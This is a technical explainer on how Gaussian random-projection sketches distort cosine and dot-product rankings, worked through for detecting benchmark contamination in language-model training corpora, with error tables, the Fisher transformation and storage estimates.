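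where T follows Student's t-distribution with q degrees of freedom, a bell curve that is hard to distinguish from the normal one when q is above 30.

The proof splits u − v into a part along w and a part perpendicular to w. The part along w adds a positive amount to the difference, proportional to ‖Rw‖². The perpendicular part adds ‖Rw‖ times a normal variable that has mean 0 and is independent of ‖Rw‖. The sum is negative when the normal variable divided by ‖Rw‖ falls below a certain negative number. Up to a constant factor, this ratio follows a t-distribution, because ‖Rw‖ is the norm of an independent normal vector.

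In the example, w·(u − v) is 0.95. If the duplicate and the unrelated vector are also perpendicular to each other, ‖u − v‖ is √(1 + 400), or 20.02, so c is 0.047 and T must exceed 0.760. The probability is 22.4 percent, which confirms the rough calculation. Other angles between the duplicate and the unrelated vector give probabilities between 22.0 and 22.7 percent.

Even an exact copy of the query would have a lower sketched dot product than this unrelated vector about 21 percent of the time. Its sketched cosine can't be lower, because identical vectors have identical sketches and their cosine is exactly 1.

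The same formula gives the flip probability for other norms:

| Norm of the unrelated vector | Probability that it outranks the duplicate | Expected number that do, out of a million such vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 10⁻³⁰ | 0 |
| 2 | about 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0 |
| 3 | about 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.13% | 1,300 |
| 10 | 6.5% | 65,000 |
| 20 | 22.4% | 224,000 |
| 50 | 38% | 381,000 |

If a judge reads the 100 highest-ranked texts, a million unrelated vectors of norm 5 are enough to push the duplicate off the list. When norms differ by a factor of two or less, the problem almost disappears. This assumes that the unrelated vectors are exactly perpendicular to the query, which gives the duplicate the largest possible lead without negative scores.

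Adding coordinates to the sketch reduces the noise only slowly. To bring the flip probability for a vector of norm 20 down to 0.1 percent, q would have to be about 4,200. A large embedding has about that many coordinates itself, so the sketch would save nothing.

Norms vary widely among word-count vectors. They can also vary widely among gradients, which some methods compare to trace a model's output back to its training data. If an auditor scales every vector to norm 1 before the projection, the first row of the table always applies.

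### The preference for long vectors without a sketch

The dot product favors long vectors even without sketching. Feng and Watanabe (2026), in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, show that only the document's norm affects the ranking, because the query's norm multiplies every document's score by the same number.

Suppose the vector of norm 20 in the example had a cosine of 0.1 with the query instead of 0. Its true dot product would be 2, more than twice the duplicate's 0.95. The full vectors would already put it first, and a more accurate sketch would only reproduce that order more reliably. The two problems need different treatment:

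| Cause | Order by full dot products | Effect of more sketch coordinates | Effect of scaling all vectors to norm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for long vectors | Long vector ahead of the duplicate | None, or more reliably wrong | Puts the duplicate first |
| Sketch noise | Duplicate ahead of the long vector | Fewer flips | Almost no flips in the example |

Whether the preference is a fault depends on the task. Feng and Watanabe trained search models in which the document's norm could influence the score, and found that the norm can carry information about relevance. In one test, they trained Contriever, an open retrieval model, with only the query vectors scaled to norm 1. It scored 33.4 when the ranking used the documents' norms and 27.3 when it used only the cosine. However, a model built on the general-purpose language model Qwen3 did not learn useful norms, even from half a million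 training examples, and using them in the ranking made its results worse.

They found no such benefit for tasks in which the two inputs are interchangeable, such as rating how similar two sentences are, and recommend cosine similarity there. Near-duplicate search is one such task, since it doesn't matter which of the two texts comes from the benchmark. The broader semantic duplicates are less symmetrical, because a training problem can contain a benchmark item as a special case. But that doesn't make vector norms useful for finding them, and the contamination checks by Spiesberger and colleagues and by NVIDIA both rank by cosine.

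### A test on Wikipedia's links

Tadić and colleagues tested their theory on the links between 2,983,494 Wikipedia pages in 2006. Each page has a row with one coordinate for every page. The coordinate is 1 if the two pages are linked in either direction and 0 otherwise, so the dot product of two rows is the number of neighbors the pages share.

The squared norm of such a row equals the page's number of links, so pages with more links have rows with larger norms. Researchers often divide each row by the number of links, which makes each coordinate the probability that a random walk steps from the page to that neighbor. The dot product of two rows is then the probability that two random walkers, one starting from each page, arrive at the same page after one step.

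Dividing each row by its page's number of links leaves the norms unequal and reverses their order. A page with d links has a row of norm √d before the division and 1/√d after it, so the pages with the fewest links now have the longest rows.

With undivided rows, the vulnerable pages become those with few links, because random errors from well-connected pages can easily exceed the scores of their true matches. For example, a page with one link can share at most one neighbor with any other page, so its true score is at most 1. With q = 256, the noise in its score with an unrelated page that has 1,024 links has a standard deviation of √(1 × 1,024)/16 = 2.

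With divided rows, the 1,024-link page's ranking suffers instead. Its true score with any page is at most 1/1,024, but the noise in its score with the unrelated one-link page has a standard deviation of 1/512, again twice that maximum.

Tadić and colleagues also prove a general result for such pairs. If one page has at least roughly q times as many links as the other and they share no neighbors, the sketched dot product ranks the page with more links as more similar to the other page than that page's own copy at least 15.8 percent of the time. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss-type guarantee still holds in these cases, but it is nearly useless. For undivided rows of two pages that have 10 million links and 10 links and share one neighbor, the true dot product is 1, but even ε = 0.01 allows a sketched value anywhere between −99 and 101.

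The researchers sorted the pages by number of links into three groups of about a million and drew 300 pages from each. They ranked pages by similarity to each of the 900 sampled pages, first with the full rows and then with sketches of 256 coordinates. They compared the two rankings using NDCG, a standard measure. It adds up the true similarities of the pages at the top of the sketched ranking, gives less weight to lower positions and divides the total by the best total possible. A value of 1 means that the top of the sketched ranking is as good as the top of the true one.

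| Average NDCG for the top 10 | Pages with few links (typically 1) | Pages with many links (typically 39) |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product, undivided rows | 0.327 | 0.899 |
| Dot product, divided rows | 0.999 | 0.602 |
| Cosine | 0.999 | 0.895 |

Each version of the dot product fails where the theory predicts. With undivided rows, results at the very top of the list are worst for pages with few links, where the average is 0.057. The paper gives the cutoff for that average as one page in one place and two in another. With divided rows, many of the low values belong to pages with 16 links or more, which is not an extreme number.

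The cosine is the same for divided and undivided rows, and it has no such weak group. Its lowest NDCG for any sampled page was about 0.75, while both dot products often fell far below that. For a single pair, the sketched cosine's standard deviation is about (1 − ρ²)/√q, which does not depend on the norms.

For pages with many links, though, the dot product of undivided rows did just as well as the cosine. The 0.999 for pages with few links is probably partly due to an easy task, because many pages with a single link must have exactly the same row as another page with the same neighbor, and a sketch always preserves identical directions. The measure compares each method with its own full-vector ranking, so the cosine's higher values show that sketches reproduce the cosine ranking well, but are no evidence that this ranking is more useful to Wikipedia readers.

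These vectors are also very different from text embeddings: they have nearly three million coordinates, almost all zero and none negative, and their norms follow directly from the number of links. The variance formula holds for any vectors, so the same mechanism applies to embeddings, but the size of the effect does not carry over because it depends on how much the norms differ and on the directions of the unrelated vectors relative to the query. An embedding model whose vectors all have similar norms would not produce failures like these.

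### Uses that need the norm

Tadić and colleagues recommend the cosine, but they write that the dot product may still be necessary, despite its errors, where the norm carries essential information. *OPORP* (2023), a paper on a faster kind of random projection, points to a body of research on finding the items with the largest dot products. That research exists because norms differ in many applications and the cosine would discard the difference. A recommendation system, for example, may use longer vectors for products that more people buy.

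For such uses, storing each vector's original norm with its sketch helps, and adds only one number per vector. The dot product can then be estimated by multiplying the sketched cosine by the two stored norms. *OPORP* shows that the variance of this estimate is the variance of the sketched cosine multiplied by both squared norms. *It's all In the (Exponential) Family* (2026) studies a more elaborate method, maximum likelihood, in which the estimate is the dot product that makes the observed sketches most probable given the known norms.

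Stored norms improve the estimates for similar vectors. In the example with q = 256, the duplicate's standard deviation falls from 0.086 to 0.006. But stored norms don't improve the estimate for the unrelated vector of norm 20. At ρ = 0, the sketched cosine has a standard deviation of 1/16, so the dot-product estimate still has a standard deviation of 20/16 = 1.25. The unrelated vector still scores higher than the duplicate about 22 percent of the time.

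Maximum likelihood can't remove this noise either. Li gives its variance for large q, which is also the theoretical lower limit for estimates from these sketches when the norms are known. For perpendicular vectors, that limit is the same 1/q times the squared norms. Anyone who needs the true dot products still has to recompute the candidates' scores from the full vectors. A contamination check doesn't require the norm, so it can rank by the sketched cosine.

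## Why the cosine of two sketches is accurate for near-duplicates

The sketched cosine is the cosine of the angle between Rx and Ry, or Rx·Ry / (‖Rx‖‖Ry‖). For near-duplicates it is much more accurate than the sketched dot product, even when all the original vectors have norm 1. Most of the improvement comes from dividing by the norms of the sketches, which corrects for the random matrix R scaling each text's vector by a slightly different factor.

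### How the norms cancel

Replacing y with 10y changes its sketch from Ry to 10Ry, because R is linear. The numerator and denominator of the fraction both grow tenfold, so the sketched cosine stays the same. It depends only on the directions of x and y, so an error calculated for vectors of norm 1 applies to vectors of any norm. The unrelated vector of norm 20 that often outscored a duplicate now gets the same cosine score as a vector of norm 1 in the same direction.

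The scale of the random matrix also cancels in the cosine. Entries with variance 1 instead of 1/q would make every sketch √q times as long without changing the angles between sketches. The choice of 1/q does affect norms, distances and dot products.

### The distribution of the sketched cosine

Tadić and colleagues derive the distribution from a representation that needs only two random vectors, whatever the original dimension d. Let x and y have norm 1 and cosine ρ. Then x is the sum of a part along y and a part perpendicular to y:

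x = ρy + √(1 − ρ²) r,

where r also has norm 1. Since R is linear, Rx = ρRy + √(1 − ρ²) Rr. Because y and r are perpendicular, Ry and Rr are independent, and each consists of q independent normal variables. Multiplying both by √q gives two vectors, N and H, whose coordinates have variance 1.

The next step is to rotate the q-dimensional space until N lies along the first axis. A rotation changes no angles. It also leaves the distribution of H the same, because a vector of independent normal variables with equal variances favors no direction. Let M₁ be the first coordinate of the rotated H and M′ the vector of its other q − 1 coordinates. The sketch of x, multiplied by √q, now has two parts:

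- Along the sketch of y, its length is ρ‖N‖ + √(1 − ρ²) M₁ (negative if it points the opposite way).
- Perpendicular to the sketch of y, its length is √(1 − ρ²) ‖M′‖.

Let θ be the angle between x and y, and φ the angle between their sketches. The cotangent of an angle is its cosine divided by its sine, so cot φ is the first length divided by the second:

cot φ = (‖N‖/‖M′‖) cot θ + M₁/‖M′‖.

The sketch thus changes the cotangent in two ways. It multiplies it by a random factor close to 1, and it adds a random number close to 0. For large q, both have a standard deviation of about 1/√q, and they are uncorrelated. The variance of cot φ is therefore about (cot²θ + 1)/q, which equals 1/(q sin²θ). A small change in the cotangent changes the cosine by sin³θ times as much, so the variance of the cosine is sin⁶θ/(q sin²θ), or sin⁴θ/q. Since sin²θ = 1 − ρ²,

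Var(sketched cosine) ≈ (1 − ρ²)²/q.

Tadić and colleagues prove that the distribution approaches a normal one with mean ρ and this variance as q grows.

Yao, Rabbani and Li (2026) point out in *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* that the coordinates of the two sketches behave like q pairs of measurements from a population with correlation ρ. The sketched cosine is the correlation in that sample, and Ronald Fisher studied its distribution in 1915. Results about sample correlations show how far the normal approximation can be trusted.

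The average of the sketched cosine is closer to zero than ρ by about ρ(1 − ρ²)/(2q). For ρ = 0.95 and q = 256, this bias is only 0.0002. Yao and colleagues write 1 − ρ instead of 1 − ρ² in this formula. That must be a mistake, because it gives a nonzero bias for vectors that point in opposite directions, whose sketched cosine is always −1.

The distribution is also skewed when ρ is close to 1. Fisher corrected for this by converting each correlation to ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), which is nearly normal with a variance of about 1/(q − 3), whatever the value of ρ. For ρ = 0.95 and q = 256, 99.7 percent of sketched cosines fall between 0.928 and 0.965. The lower limit is further from 0.95 than the upper one, so a duplicate is a little more likely to fall below a threshold far under ρ than the simple variance formula implies.

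### Why the error vanishes for parallel vectors

The standard deviation, sin²θ/√q, contains the sine of the angle twice, for two separate reasons.

First, two nearly parallel vectors have most of their length in common. The matrix may stretch and rotate this common part, but it does so equally for both vectors. Only the small perpendicular part, of length sin θ, can change the angle between them. The sketched angle therefore has a standard deviation of about sin θ/√q radians.

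The second reason is that the cosine hardly changes near an angle of zero. A small error in the angle θ changes the cosine by only about sin θ times that error.

| At q = 256 | ρ = 0.95 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| True angle | 18.2° | 90° |
| Standard deviation of the sketched angle | 1.1° | 3.6° |
| Standard deviation of the sketched cosine | 0.006 | 0.063 |

If x is a positive multiple of y, there is no perpendicular part. Rx is then the same multiple of Ry, so the sketched cosine is exactly 1 for every random matrix, apart from rounding errors. Tadić and colleagues also show that any other pair has zero probability of a sketched cosine of exactly 1, provided the sketch has at least two coordinates. With only one, every sketched cosine is 1 or −1. They note that an earlier bound, from a 2014 paper by Devansh Arpit and colleagues, still allowed an error for parallel vectors.

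A training chunk identical to a benchmark item always gets the highest possible score, however short the sketch. But if the chunk also contains other text, its embedding is different, so the true cosine is below 1 and the sketch adds some error.

### Three estimates of the same cosine

Suppose a benchmark item and its near-duplicate have a true cosine of 0.95, and the sketches have 256 coordinates. A search could compare them in three ways:

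| Method | Standard deviation if both norms are 1 | Standard deviation if the norms are 2 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product of the raw sketches | 0.086 (true value 0.95) | 0.86 (true value 9.5) |
| Scale the vectors to norm 1, sketch them and take the dot product | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Cosine of the sketches | 0.006 | 0.006 |

Scaling the original vectors to norm 1 makes the error the same for all norms, but it is still 14 times as large as the error of the sketched cosine. The representation with N and M₁ shows where this error comes from. For vectors of norm 1,

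Rx·Ry = ρ‖N‖²/q + √(1 − ρ²) M₁‖N‖/q.

The first term has a variance of 2ρ²/q and the second a variance of (1 − ρ²)/q. At ρ = 0.95, the first term accounts for 95 percent of the total variance. The first term varies because the matrix makes both sketches too long or too short by nearly the same factor, which changes their dot product but not the angle between them.

For example, suppose the sketches of two vectors of norm 1 have squared norms of 1.10 and 1.08 and a dot product of 1.04. A cosine can't exceed 1, but at ρ = 0.95 the sketched dot product exceeds 1 more than a quarter of the time. Dividing the dot product by √(1.10 × 1.08), or about 1.09, gives a sketched cosine of 0.954.

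Li compares the two variances and concludes that one should always normalize. Yet the benefit depends heavily on how similar the vectors are:

| True cosine | Standard deviation, dot product of unit vectors' sketches (q = 256) | Standard deviation, sketched cosine (q = 256) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 0.5 | 0.070 | 0.047 |
| 0.8 | 0.080 | 0.023 |
| 0.95 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 0.088 | 0.001 |

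To match the sketched cosine's accuracy at ρ = 0.95, the dot product would need a sketch about 200 times as long, or about 51,000 coordinates. At ρ = 0.5, it would need a sketch a little over twice as long.

Using the cosine helps less with semantic duplicates than with near-duplicates. In the Olmo 3 search, the share of duplicates rose steeply at cosines between 0.4 and 0.7, where the sketched cosine's error is only 1.3 to 2.4 times smaller than the dot product's. The paraphrase in the earlier example, whose cosine fell from 0.76 to 0.73, shows a typical error, since the standard deviation for such a pair is 0.026 at q = 256.

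### Normalizing before and after the projection

Many embedding models return vectors with norm 1. The dot product of two such vectors equals their cosine, so search software can use the dot product and skip dividing by the norms. This shortcut is not safe for sketches of those vectors.

Even when all the vectors have norm 1, the random matrix gives their sketches different norms. These norms are close to 1, with a standard deviation of about 1/√(2q), or 4.4 percent for q = 256. Among a million such sketches, the longest will have a norm of about 1.2 and the shortest about 0.8.

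Dividing each sketch by its own norm before storing it makes the dot product of two stored vectors equal to the sketched cosine, and the search needs no extra storage or computation. Scaling the original vectors beforehand doesn't change this result, because dividing by the sketch's norm removes the scale factor. An auditor who only wants a ranking can leave the query's sketch unnormalized, but a fixed threshold requires normalizing both the query and stored sketches.

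Forgetting the second normalization matters most when a hard negative scores almost as high as a duplicate. Suppose all the original vectors have norm 1, q is 256, and the duplicate has a cosine of 0.95 with the benchmark item and the hard negative 0.90. Suppose also that the two differ from the item in unrelated ways, meaning that the parts of their vectors perpendicular to the item are also perpendicular to each other. Tadić and colleagues' formula for flips then gives a probability of about 7 percent that the sketched dot product ranks the hard negative first. With normalized sketches, Fisher's approximation gives a probability below 1 in 100,000. Normalizing removes the advantage that a hard negative gets in the dot product when its sketch happens to be too long.

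### Putting the norm back

Applications that need dot products can multiply the sketched cosine by the two stored norms.

Wu and Lindgren (2016), in *Rescaled JL Embedding*, a university course project, build the norm into the sketch itself. They replace Rx with

f(x) = ‖x‖ Rx/‖Rx‖,

which has the direction of the sketch and exactly the norm of the original vector. The dot product of f(x) and f(y) is the sketched cosine times both original norms, so ordinary dot-product software can use these vectors, and there is no extra number to store. Keeping the norm separately is more flexible, because the same normalized sketches then serve for both cosines and dot products.

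Wu and Lindgren prove that the error stays below p(θ)‖x‖‖y‖ at least three quarters of the time. The factor p(θ) is zero for parallel vectors and rises to 2/√q for perpendicular ones. To make a larger error less likely, they take the median of estimates from several independent matrices. In simulations, they reduced random vectors from 100 coordinates to 10, and the rescaled dot products were visibly less scattered than the standard ones. Rescaling also helped when they used a faster type of random matrix to reduce vectors from 1,024 coordinates to 20, especially at small angles.

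For Euclidean distances, however, they found that rescaling can make the estimates worse. An ordinary sketch's error is proportional to the distance, so it is tiny for near-duplicates, but rescaling the two sketches by slightly different factors adds more error.

If the original vectors all have norm 1, an auditor can estimate their cosine ρ from the distance between the sketches. The squared distance between the original vectors is 2 − 2ρ, so 1 − ‖Rx − Ry‖²/2 estimates ρ, with a standard deviation of (1 − ρ)√(2/q). At ρ = 0.95 and q = 256, that is 0.0044, compared with 0.0061 for the sketched cosine. In the numerical example, the squared distance between the sketches is 1.10 + 1.08 − 2 × 1.04 = 0.10, so the estimate is 0.95.

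Software that ranks sketches of unit vectors by Euclidean distance therefore doesn't need to normalize the sketches if the auditor is looking only for near-duplicates. The sketched cosine is more accurate than the distance estimate when the true cosine is below about 0.41. For unrelated texts, its standard deviation is 0.063, compared with 0.088 for the distance estimate. This favors the sketched cosine in a search for semantic duplicates, which uses lower thresholds that more unrelated texts could cross by chance.

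### The most accurate estimate from the same sketches

In 2006, Ping Li, Trevor Hastie and Kenneth Church published the maximum likelihood estimator for sketches whose original norms are known. For original vectors of norm 1, let a be the dot product of the sketches, and m₁ and m₂ their squared norms. The estimate t is the solution of a cubic equation:

t³ − at² + (m₁ + m₂ − 1)t − a = 0.

Li gives its variance for large q as

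(1 − ρ²)²/((1 + ρ²)q).

This estimate is no better than the others at ρ = 0, but its advantage grows with similarity. At ρ = 0.95, its standard deviation is 0.0044, just over a quarter lower than the sketched cosine's. Matching that with the sketched cosine would take a sketch 1.9 times as long.

The cubic is easier to understand when rearranged:

t = a − (t/(1 + t²)) × (m₁ + m₂ − 2).

Both squared norms should be 1, so m₁ + m₂ − 2 measures how much the matrix has stretched the two vectors. The estimator subtracts the error that this stretching probably caused in the dot product. For near-duplicates, the weight t/(1 + t²) is always close to 0.5. In the example, the stretching is 0.18, so the estimate is 1.04 − 0.09 = 0.95. With a weight of exactly 0.5, the formula becomes 1 − ‖Rx − Ry‖²/2, so the simple distance estimate does almost as well.

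This kind of correction uses a control variate, a quantity with a known average whose deviation from that average helps correct another estimate. The best weight for the correction depends on the unknown cosine. *It's all In the (Exponential) Family* proves that, under certain conditions, a control variate estimate with the best weight has the same variance as maximum likelihood for large samples. Its algorithm starts with a rough estimate, uses it to calculate the weight, updates the estimate and repeats. In the paper's experiments, this algorithm was faster and numerically more stable than several standard methods for solving the likelihood equation.

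The cubic estimator is still awkward for searching a corpus. It requires a separate calculation for every pair, and the equation occasionally has more than one real solution, though Li notes that this becomes exponentially rarer as q grows. *OPORP* adds that the estimate can't be written as a dot product of two stored vectors, the form most search indexes use. An auditor could apply the estimator only to shortlisted candidates, but recomputing their full vectors would give the exact cosine.

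### A check on language-model embeddings

The variance formula should hold for text embeddings as well as random vectors. Yao and colleagues checked this as a preliminary to their main work on privacy.

They study systems in which a language model looks up passages in a private collection before it answers. Attackers can word their questions so that the model repeats private passages. As a defense, the researchers replace the embeddings of passages and questions with Gaussian sketches, usually of 100 coordinates.

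In the preliminary check, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote 100 passages of "domain knowledge" and 100 questions for each. The cosine between every question and every passage was computed before and after projection, and the absolute errors were averaged. The test was repeated with random vectors as a control. The average error fell towards zero as the sketches got longer. The paper plots the errors but doesn't give their values in the text. The variance formula implies an average error of at most about 0.08 for 100 coordinates and 0.02 for 1,600, with smaller errors for more similar pairs.

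This supports the theory, but it is weak evidence about how well sketches find contamination, because a question and a passage that might answer it are not near-duplicates. An average over all pairs is also a poor measure of the rare large errors that determine which texts rank highest in a long list.

The researchers also tested retrieval from more than 90,000 documents in HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several documents. Their sketches shortened the vectors from 3,584 coordinates to 100. The average cosine between the retrieved and the correct documents was 0.75 both with and without the projection. However, this measure hardly distinguishes good retrieval from none, because a model with no access to the documents scored 0.73 when it wrote the supporting facts itself. Word overlap with the correct documents, a more informative measure, fell from 59.7 to 57.1 percent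 with the projection, compared with 49.6 percent for the model without documents.

Results were less consistent on legal cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Sketches of 100 coordinates reduced the answer score from 97.3 to 95.4 with Qwen3-4B, but from 97.2 to 66.7 with the smaller Llama3-1B. The theory of the sketched cosine doesn't explain such a large difference between models, and the paper doesn't isolate its cause.

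The scale of the projection matrix cancels in a cosine, so the variance of its entries should not affect a search by cosine. Yet in one experiment, the model predicted text less well when the variance was much larger or smaller than 1/q, and the researchers concluded that 1/q is the best choice. Either some step of their system used distances or dot products, or something else caused the difference.

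They argue that sketching protects private passages partly because it sometimes replaces the best match with a close runner-up. This is also a risk for contamination checks. Suppose the best match has a cosine of 0.95 with the query and the runner-up 0.94, and the two differ from the query in unrelated ways. By Fisher's approximation, the runner-up's sketch scores higher about 19 percent of the time with 100 coordinates and 8 percent of the time with 256. A check that uses only the top result would then sometimes miss the closest duplicate, while one that sends the top 100 to a judge would still include both texts if they only swapped ranks.

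## How long a sketch must be and what it saves across a corpus

A sketch of 256 coordinates usually estimates the cosine of a near-duplicate pair to within about 0.01. But checking a whole corpus takes trillions of comparisons, so errors that are extremely rare in one comparison may still occur in some of them. The standard proof that covers every comparison requires sketches longer than the original vectors. If the check only has to determine whether each pair is above or below a threshold, a few hundred coordinates are usually enough.

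### A guarantee for every pair at once

The standard proof uses the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the errors' separate probabilities. If two comparisons each have a 1 percent chance of a large error, the chance of at least one large error is at most 2 percent. It is 1.99 percent if the errors are independent and 1 percent if they always occur together. The bound holds in both cases, so the proof can use it even though all the sketches come from the same matrix R and their errors are not independent.

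Tadić and colleagues apply the bound to N vectors, which form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. For vectors of norm 1, they prove that every sketched dot product is within ε of the true one, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if

q ≥ 4(1 + ε)/ε² × ln(N(N − 1)/δ).

For a billion chunks, an error of 0.05 and a failure chance of 1 percent, this bound requires 1,680 × 46.05, or about 77,000, coordinates. The theorem for the sketched cosine limits the error to ε(1 − ρ²) and requires slightly more, about 80,000. Large embedding models return vectors of around 4,096 coordinates, so the sketch would be almost twenty times as long as the original vector.

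Nearly all of these pairs consist of two training chunks, which a contamination check never compares. Applying the same bounds only to pairs of a chunk and a benchmark item helps surprisingly little:

| Pairs covered | Number of pairs | q for the dot product of unit vectors | q for the cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs among a billion chunks | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 77,000 | 80,000 |
| Every chunk with each of 10,000 benchmark items | 10¹³ | 59,000 | 62,000 |

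The number of pairs falls by a factor of 50,000, but q depends only on its logarithm.

For perpendicular vectors, the true probability of an error above ε shrinks about as fast as e^(−qε²/2), while the bounds shrink only about as fast as e^(−qε²/4). Using the exact probabilities would lower the two requirements to about 34,000 and 26,000 coordinates, which is still far too many. A different kind of projection won't solve the problem either. Fandina, Høgsgaard and Larsen note in *The Fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform is Even Faster* that a length proportional to (ln N)/ε² is known to be optimal for preserving all the distances in any set of N points.

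The theorems give sketch lengths that are sufficient, so they don't show that a sketch of 256 coordinates fails. They give no information about sketches much shorter than those lengths. The cosine theorem covers only ε up to 0.05, and the dot-product bound, applied to 10¹³ pairs at q = 256, would allow an error of more than 1.

The guarantee is also much stronger than a contamination check needs. With ε = 0.05, any two pairs of texts whose true cosines differ by more than 0.1 would keep their order. Errors would be below 0.005 for near-duplicates with a cosine of 0.95 and below 0.05 for unrelated texts. Unrelated texts don't need that much accuracy, because a threshold of 0.85 would reject them even if their sketched cosine were 0.2 instead of 0.

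### Which errors cross the threshold

A check with a fixed threshold goes wrong only when the sketched and true cosines are on opposite sides of the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85 and an unrelated chunk has a true cosine of at most 0.5 with the benchmark item, the sketch must overestimate the cosine by at least 0.35 to raise a false alarm.

The exact distribution of the sketched cosine gives the probability of such an error for one pair, and the union bound extends it to all 10¹³ pairs. With only 140 coordinates, the chance that any of these pairs crosses the threshold is below 1 percent. The calculation that gave 62,000 used the same number of pairs and the same failure chance.

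A sketch can't offer the same guarantee for pairs close to the threshold. A pair with a true cosine of 0.849 gets an estimated cosine above 0.85 about 41 percent of the time, even with 4,000 coordinates. This error matters little, because a full-vector search at 0.85 would separate this pair from one at 0.851 even though the two are almost equally similar. The important pairs are hard negatives well below the threshold and duplicates well above it.

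### False alarms and misses at 0.85

After Fisher's conversion of correlations, known as the Fisher transformation,

z(r) = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

the sketched cosine has a standard deviation of about 1/√(q − 3) whatever the true cosine, which makes the error rates easy to calculate. For q = 64:

1. The transformed values are 0.867 for a hard negative at ρ = 0.7, 1.256 for the threshold and 1.832 for a duplicate at ρ = 0.95.
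2. The standard deviation is 1/√61, or 0.128.
3. The hard negative has to move up by 0.389, which is 3.0 standard deviations. The chance of that is about 0.12 percent.
4. The duplicate has to move down by 0.576, which is 4.5 standard deviations. The chance of that is about 3 in a million.

The duplicate is less likely to be misclassified even though its cosine is closer to the threshold (0.10 away, compared with 0.15), because the error of a sketched cosine shrinks as the vectors become parallel.

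Fisher's approximation is less reliable for very rare errors. At q = 256, it gives the hard negative a false-alarm rate of 3 in 10 billion, while the exact distribution gives 5 in 10 billion. The table below uses the exact distribution for the pairs at 0.70 and 0.95 and a close approximation to it for the other two.

| Pair | True cosine | Error | q = 64 | q = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard negative | 0.70 | False alarm | 0.14% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
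| Hard negative | 0.80 | False alarm | 12% | 0.65% |
| Duplicate | 0.90 | Miss | 3.9% | 0.03% |
| Duplicate | 0.95 | Miss | 0.0003% | about 10⁻¹⁹ |

Suppose a million chunks in a corpus are hard negatives with a cosine of 0.7 to some benchmark item, and ten are duplicates with a cosine of 0.95. A search with 64 coordinates will almost certainly find all ten duplicates, along with about 1,400 hard negatives. With 256 coordinates, the expected number of false alarms is 0.0005. In this example, using 64 coordinates instead of 256 therefore adds about 1,400 false alarms but misses almost no additional duplicates.

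Duplicates are likely to be similarly rare in real corpora. Even in the most contaminated dataset reported in *K2-Horizon*, the word-overlap scan matched only 0.026 percent of the documents. When duplicates are this rare, nearly all the extra documents flagged by a noisier search are false positives.

### A lower threshold for the sketches

At q = 64, the sketch search misses about one in 25 duplicates with a cosine similarity of 0.90, and nearly half of those just above 0.85. The auditor can recover most of the missed duplicates by searching the sketches with a lower threshold, then applying the original threshold to the full vectors of the results.

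The Fisher transformation also shows how far to lower the threshold. To keep 99 percent of the pairs whose true cosine is exactly 0.85, the threshold has to drop by 2.33 standard deviations on the transformed scale, to a cosine of 0.80 for sketches of 256 coordinates and 0.74 for sketches of 64. Duplicates with higher cosines will pass more often.

At these thresholds, the length of the sketch matters much more for the number of false alarms:

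| | q = 64 | q = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the sketched cosine | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Share of pairs at a true cosine of 0.85 that pass | 99% | 99% |
| Share of hard negatives at 0.70 that pass | 27% | 0.013% |
| Candidates from a million such hard negatives | 270,000 | 130 |

Both searches find the same share of borderline duplicates, but the shorter sketch does so only by passing on more than a quarter of the hard negatives. So how long a sketch should be depends mainly on how many texts lie somewhat below the threshold and how much work it takes to recheck them. The number of such texts depends on the corpus, the benchmark and the embedding model, so an auditor can't calculate it in advance but can estimate it by comparing the benchmark with a random sample of full vectors.

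A search for semantic duplicates may need a lower cosine threshold because their wording can differ greatly from the benchmark item's. At lower cosines, sketches are less accurate, and ordinary texts on the same subject are likely to be far more common. With a sketch length chosen for near-duplicates at 0.85, a search at 0.5 may return too many matches to review.

### Errors that occur together

These rates are averages over many draws of R, whereas an auditor draws R once and uses it for every pair. Reusing R instead of drawing a new matrix for each pair doesn't change the average number of errors, but the errors tend to bunch together.

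The bunching is easiest to see with near-identical texts. If a website publishes the same page a thousand times with different dates, their vectors point in almost the same direction, and so do their sketches, so either nearly all of them cross the threshold or nearly none do. For the same reason, ten almost identical copies of a leaked question give the search little more chance of finding the leak than one copy does.

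Errors are also correlated when the training texts share only their resemblance to the benchmark item. If R stretches the item's vector, it also stretches the part of each training vector that points the same way, so all the sketched cosines come out too high. For two training texts that each have a cosine of ρ with the item and are otherwise unrelated, the correlation between the errors is about ρ²/2, or 0.25 at ρ = 0.7.

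This is enough to make the candidate list much longer for some benchmark items than for others. In the example with a million hard negatives, 64 coordinates and a threshold of 0.85, the average is about 1,400 false alarms per item, but a typical item gets only about 400. About one item in six gets more than 2,000, and another one in six gets fewer than 80. A check that cuts every list at 1,000 texts without first sorting them by full cosine could lose a duplicate from a long list.

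Repeating a search with the same sketches won't reveal these errors, because it returns the same results. Sketches from a new matrix would have independent errors, but making them requires the full vectors.

### Storing ten billion chunks

The figures below are for a hypothetical corpus of 10 billion chunks. For comparison, Spiesberger and colleagues got about 350 million chunks from their text, most of it a 1 percent sample of Olmo 3's pre-training data. The full dataset would yield roughly 35 billion.

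If each full vector has 4,096 coordinates and each coordinate takes up 16 bits (two bytes), storage comes to:

| | Bytes per chunk | 10 billion chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Text, at the average chunk size in the Olmo 3 search | about 740 | 7.4 TB |
| Full vector, 4,096 coordinates | 8,192 | 82 TB |
| Sketch, 256 coordinates | 512 | 5.1 TB |
| Sketch, 64 coordinates | 128 | 1.3 TB |

The full vectors take up eleven times as much space as the text they represent, while the longer sketches take up less than the text. The matrix R adds only 2 megabytes for q = 256 at 16 bits per entry, and an auditor who can regenerate it from the same random seed doesn't have to store it.

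The saving depends on the embedding model. Full vectors from a small model that returns 1,024 coordinates would need 20 terabytes, and a sketch of 256 coordinates would save a factor of four instead of sixteen. For a post-training dataset of two million samples, even the longer vectors take only 16 gigabytes, which fits in a laptop's memory, so there is no reason to sketch them.

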